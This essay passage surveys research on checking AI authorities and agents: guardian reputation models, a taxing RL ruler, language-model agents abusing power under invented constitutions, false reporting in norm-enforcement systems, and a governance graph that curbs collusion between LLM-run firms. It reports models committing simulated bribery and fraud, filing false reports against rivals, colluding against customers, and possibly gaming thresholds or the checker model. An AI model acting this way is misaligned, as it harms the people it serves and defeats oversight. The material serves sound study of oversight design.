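One solution is for each guardian to be easier to watch than the people it guards. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi et al., 2024) develops this idea in a mathematical model with one social dilemma nested inside another. Concern for reputation can't solve the main dilemma alone, because cooperating requires too much sacrifice or is too hard for others to observe. The second dilemma is whether to contribute to an institution that changes the payoffs of the main dilemma. If contributing requires little sacrifice and is easy to observe, concern for reputation can be enough to sustain the institution, which then creates the stronger incentives needed to solve the main dilemma.

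The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology illustrates the model with a community that appoints detectives to protect a forest. The detectives might be corrupt, but they are easier to watch than everyone who uses the forest, and they could lose their jobs and social standing if they got a bad reputation.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a good name is worth 20 to each villager. A villager gives up 10 by using the forest sparingly, and the neighbours notice overuse one time in ten. An overuser therefore loses only 2 in expected reputation, so everyone overuses the forest. Now suppose the villagers pay detectives. Each villager's share of the cost is 1, and the neighbours notice half of those who don't pay, so refusing means an expected loss of 10. A detective gives up 4 by working honestly, and villagers notice half of all corruption, so being corrupt also means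 an expected loss of 10. If the detectives expose overuse six times in ten, the expected loss from overuse rises to 12, and villagers use the forest sparingly even though they care no more about reputation than before.

*Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026), an essay on the model, compares such an institution to a lever, which amplifies a force but can't create one. The essay sums up the answer to the regress as "The guarded guard the guardians." Villagers watch the detectives who watch them, so the chain of checks becomes a loop.

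The loop works only if guarding the guardians is the easier problem. This seems plausible for the fishing regulator described earlier, because there is only one regulator and each agent can check its own fine. It is much less plausible for an authority that can lie to each agent about what the others earned. The model also relies on motives that people already have, such as a detective's concern about losing a job. Reputation influences a program's behavior only if it affects the reward the program learns from, so the designer has to supply this motive.

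### A ruler without checks

An unchecked authority might still treat its agents well enough that it can keep taxing them. Aslan Dizaji tested a related situation by extending the AI Economist, in which agents and a planner learn by reinforcement. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) summarises an earlier study in which the planner was an "arbitrary ruler" that collected taxes.

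The earlier study compared two environments. When natural resources lay in isolated bands, all the agents eventually became powerless against the ruler, and the ruler's net tax revenue fell to zero. When resources were spread evenly, the society divided into distinct social classes, and the ruler kept collecting taxes.

The first result suggests that a ruler's interest in future revenue may not protect its subjects. The ruler ended up with nothing, but the agents did not regain their power. In the second environment, the ruler had a stable income, but society was stratified. Dizaji's summary gives no figures and does not define the limits of the ruler's power, so it is weak evidence about how common either outcome would be.

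Another of Dizaji's studies varied who controls the spending of tax revenue. In its "libertarian" system, the planner sets the tax rates but each agent decides how to invest its own taxes in growing or extracting resources. In the intermediate system, the planner invests according to the agents' votes. In the "utilitarian" system, the planner decides everything. Dizaji reports that the libertarian system produced more wealth and less equality. Whether giving agents some of the planner's powers improved the outcome therefore depends on how one weighs wealth against equality.

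### Corruption under different constitutions

Three studies from 2026 test institutions on language models instead of reinforcement learners. The models respond to instructions and a record of recent events, and none of the experiments trains them on the rewards or penalties they receive. The results therefore show how existing models behave under an institution, but may not show how agents would behave after learning from it over thousands of episodes.

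*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) gives each agent the role of a government body, such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank, and compares three invented constitutions. The "communist" one has 21 bodies and concentrates power in the executive. The "socialist" one has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. The "federal" one has 28 and separates the executive, legislature and courts.

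Another language model read the transcripts and scored passages for abuses of power such as bribery, fraud and favouritism. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one clear abuse of any kind, then the percentage with severe corruption from a narrower list of abuses.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 / 50.0 | 30.0 / 10.0 | 75.0 / 16.7 |
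| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 | 80.0 / 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 80 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. The table supports a weaker claim. Structure seems to matter for GPT-5 mini and Claude. But under the socialist constitution, the rate of any abuse ranges from 10 per cent for Claude to 70 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, a gap about as large as the differences between constitutions.

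Separating powers did not reliably reduce corruption either. The federal constitution has an audit office, two legislative chambers and independent courts, yet Claude abused its power more often under it than under the constitution with a concentrated executive. This may be because the amount of text differed between conditions, and a single bad passage makes the whole run count as a failure.

Each figure also comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so the uncertainty is large. The scoring model was reasonably accurate on a sample of 200 passages. Human raters agreed with 82 per cent of its corruption flags, and it found 74 per cent of the passages they considered corrupt. Results from GPT-5 mini were broadly similar without the political labels, which suggests that the labels alone did not cause the abuses.

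### When agents misuse the enforcement system

An authority that can't watch everyone may ask agents to report one another. This gives the agents some power over enforcement, which they can misuse. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested such reporting in three simulated settings, where agents competed for attention on social media, competed to provide chatbot services, or shared a fishery. Each setting had written norms, and agents could report violations to the platform.

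Half the agents in each group were "bad". In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings, and the good agents on good advice and secure code for comparison. In the other versions, the bad agents had instructions to win aggressively, and some of these instructions also suggested misusing the reports.

The simplest system removes any agent that someone reports. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports against competitors. In those two settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this difference was strategic, because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the others, while in the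 other two settings removing any rival is useful.

They then compared five ways of handling reports. A score of 1 means the system is no better than random at removing bad agents while sparing good ones, and higher scores are better. The figures are for the fine-tuned agents.

| System | What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
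| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | As above, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Reports from reliable agents carry more weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As above, but each further false report costs more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire removes agents for false reports, which punishes honest mistakes as harshly as abuse. This helps explain why it did worse than random in the chatbot setting. But it was the best system in that setting against agents explicitly told to misuse reports, with a score of 6.83.

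EscRepVote gives a reporter with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports a reliability of

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where $k$ sets the penalty for false reports. A new agent starts at about 0.67. If $k$ is 3, its reliability falls to 0.21 after three valid and three false reports. RepVote, which weights valid and false reports equally, would leave it at 0.56, so an agent could hide some false reports among true ones. The platform checks an accused agent only when the combined reliability of its accusers is high enough. An unreliable reporter is ignored and not removed.

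EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, so it is probably the best choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agent to expect. But it moves some of the problem to the language model that checks the reports. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target this checker directly, and they did not test such attacks.

### Binding the authority with public rules

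Another approach limits what the authority can do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts an authority's rules in a public file called a *governance graph*. The graph lists a firm's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the conditions for moving between them. The program that enforces the rules can make only the moves in the file. It records each move in a log where it can add entries but not delete them, and a cryptographic fingerprint shows which version of the rules was in force.

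The experiment concerns cooperation that society does *not* want. Two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of two products to make. Prices fall as total output rises. The firms can therefore profit at their customers' expense by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. An authority can deter this if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from a round of collusion, $p$ is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, and $S$ is the expected loss from that sanction. If collusion earns an extra 100 and leads to a sanction a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least 400. It has to cost more if the firms can collude for several rounds before the authority responds.

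The researchers compared firms with no rules, firms whose prompts included a ban on collusion, and firms under the governance graph. They ran 90 simulations for each condition, using three models and all three pairings between them, and graded collusion from 0 to 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
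| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect, and two firms run by GPT-5 mini colluded more with it than without it. Collusion fell under the governance graph for every model and pairing. The authority had to act often to achieve this, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines across the 90 runs. Firms under the graph also received a notice about their standing in every round, so enforcement was not the only difference between the graph and the ban.

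The public rules restrained the enforcer in one respect. The program rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence had not lasted long enough, and it carried out only 12 suspensions. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote the rules, and an enforcer bound by a harmful rule would apply it just as strictly. The log also protects agents only if someone reads it and can act on what they find.

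The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the authority looked for collusion using market concentration and specialisation, and the grades measure the same two things. Firms could have learned to avoid the warning signs without competing much harder. The 16 per cent fall in total profit is more independent evidence, but the fines may explain part of it. The paper acknowledges that firms might game fixed thresholds, and proposes training agents on an institution's sanctions in future. That would be a much harder test, because the agents could learn to find loopholes over many episodes.

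### Replacing the authority with peers

If every authority needs a guardian, one alternative is to have no central authority. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues let reinforcement learners reward one another. Each agent adjusts the rewards it gives based on how they changed the others' behaviour, aiming to raise its own reward from the environment minus a penalty for what it gives away.

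Letting agents reward each other has advantages over a central authority. No single party controls all the incentives, so nobody can corrupt the whole system by bribing one party. An agent that gives rewards also has a reason to avoid waste. In Escape Room, the agents who got out learned to reward those who pulled the lever, and groups of two and three came close to the best possible total. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving rewards succeeded only in some runs, because they faced the same delayed feedback as a central authority trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

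In Cleanup, one agent learned to clear the waste while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total was close to that of a single program controlling both agents and well above that of ordinary learners, who competed for apples. Each method had only five runs in this game.

Each agent pursued its own interests, so these good totals depended on those interests happening to align. Yang and colleagues also paired a reward-giving agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary learner came to cooperate in return for rewards, while the reward-giving agent defected. When two reward-giving agents played each other, both cooperated and achieved a higher total.

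The same thing could happen in our prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. It has to give the cooperator slightly more than 1 to stop it from defecting too, which leaves the defector with almost 4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The cooperator ends up with barely more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. An agent with this much influence over another's learning is in much the same position as an authority that keeps the whole gain from cooperation.

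Yang and colleagues recognise that preventing such misuse is an open problem. Their agents can't refuse a reward, but the researchers suggest that more intelligent agents might accept only some rewards. Refusing would not help much in the example, because the cooperator is slightly better off accepting the terms than going back to mutual defection. It would need to bargain for better terms or be able to influence the other agent in return.

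### What each kind of check has to see

Audits, divided powers and peer incentives each need different information, and each has a different weak point.

| Arrangement | What someone has to observe | Who may remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Whether the authority took bribes or broke its rules | The auditor |
| Divided powers | How each body uses its own power | The bodies acting together |
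| Peer incentives | What other agents do and how they respond to rewards | Agents with the most influence over others |

Audits need the least information, because an auditor needs to examine only a small sample of decisions if the penalty is large enough. In the bribery example, catching a corrupt judge in 5 per cent of rounds was enough. But audits offer no protection if the auditor is corrupt.

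Dividing power avoids relying on one auditor, though it works best when the bodies fail independently. Suppose an act needs approval from two bodies, and each wrongly approves one corrupt act in five. One corrupt act in 25 gets through if their mistakes are independent, but one in five does if both bodies run the same model and make the same mistakes. The poor results for the federal constitution may be partly due to shared mistakes, since the same model played all 28 bodies.

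Peer incentives need the most information. In the ideal form of Yang and colleagues' method, agents know one another's policies and how those policies change. In a decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour but still has to know their observations and rewards. This version also worked, though the agents learned more slowly. With 100 agents, there are 9,900 relationships between agents to track, compared with one if an auditor watches a single authority.

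The agents could instead monitor the authority themselves. If each of 100 agents independently checks the authority in 1 per cent of rounds, at least one of them checks it in 63 per cent of rounds. This could deter far more corruption than an auditor who finds it 5 per cent of the time, and the authority would have to bribe many agents to avoid discovery. But this works only if a single agent can recognise a breach from what it sees, its report can have consequences for the authority, and false reports don't discredit honest ones.
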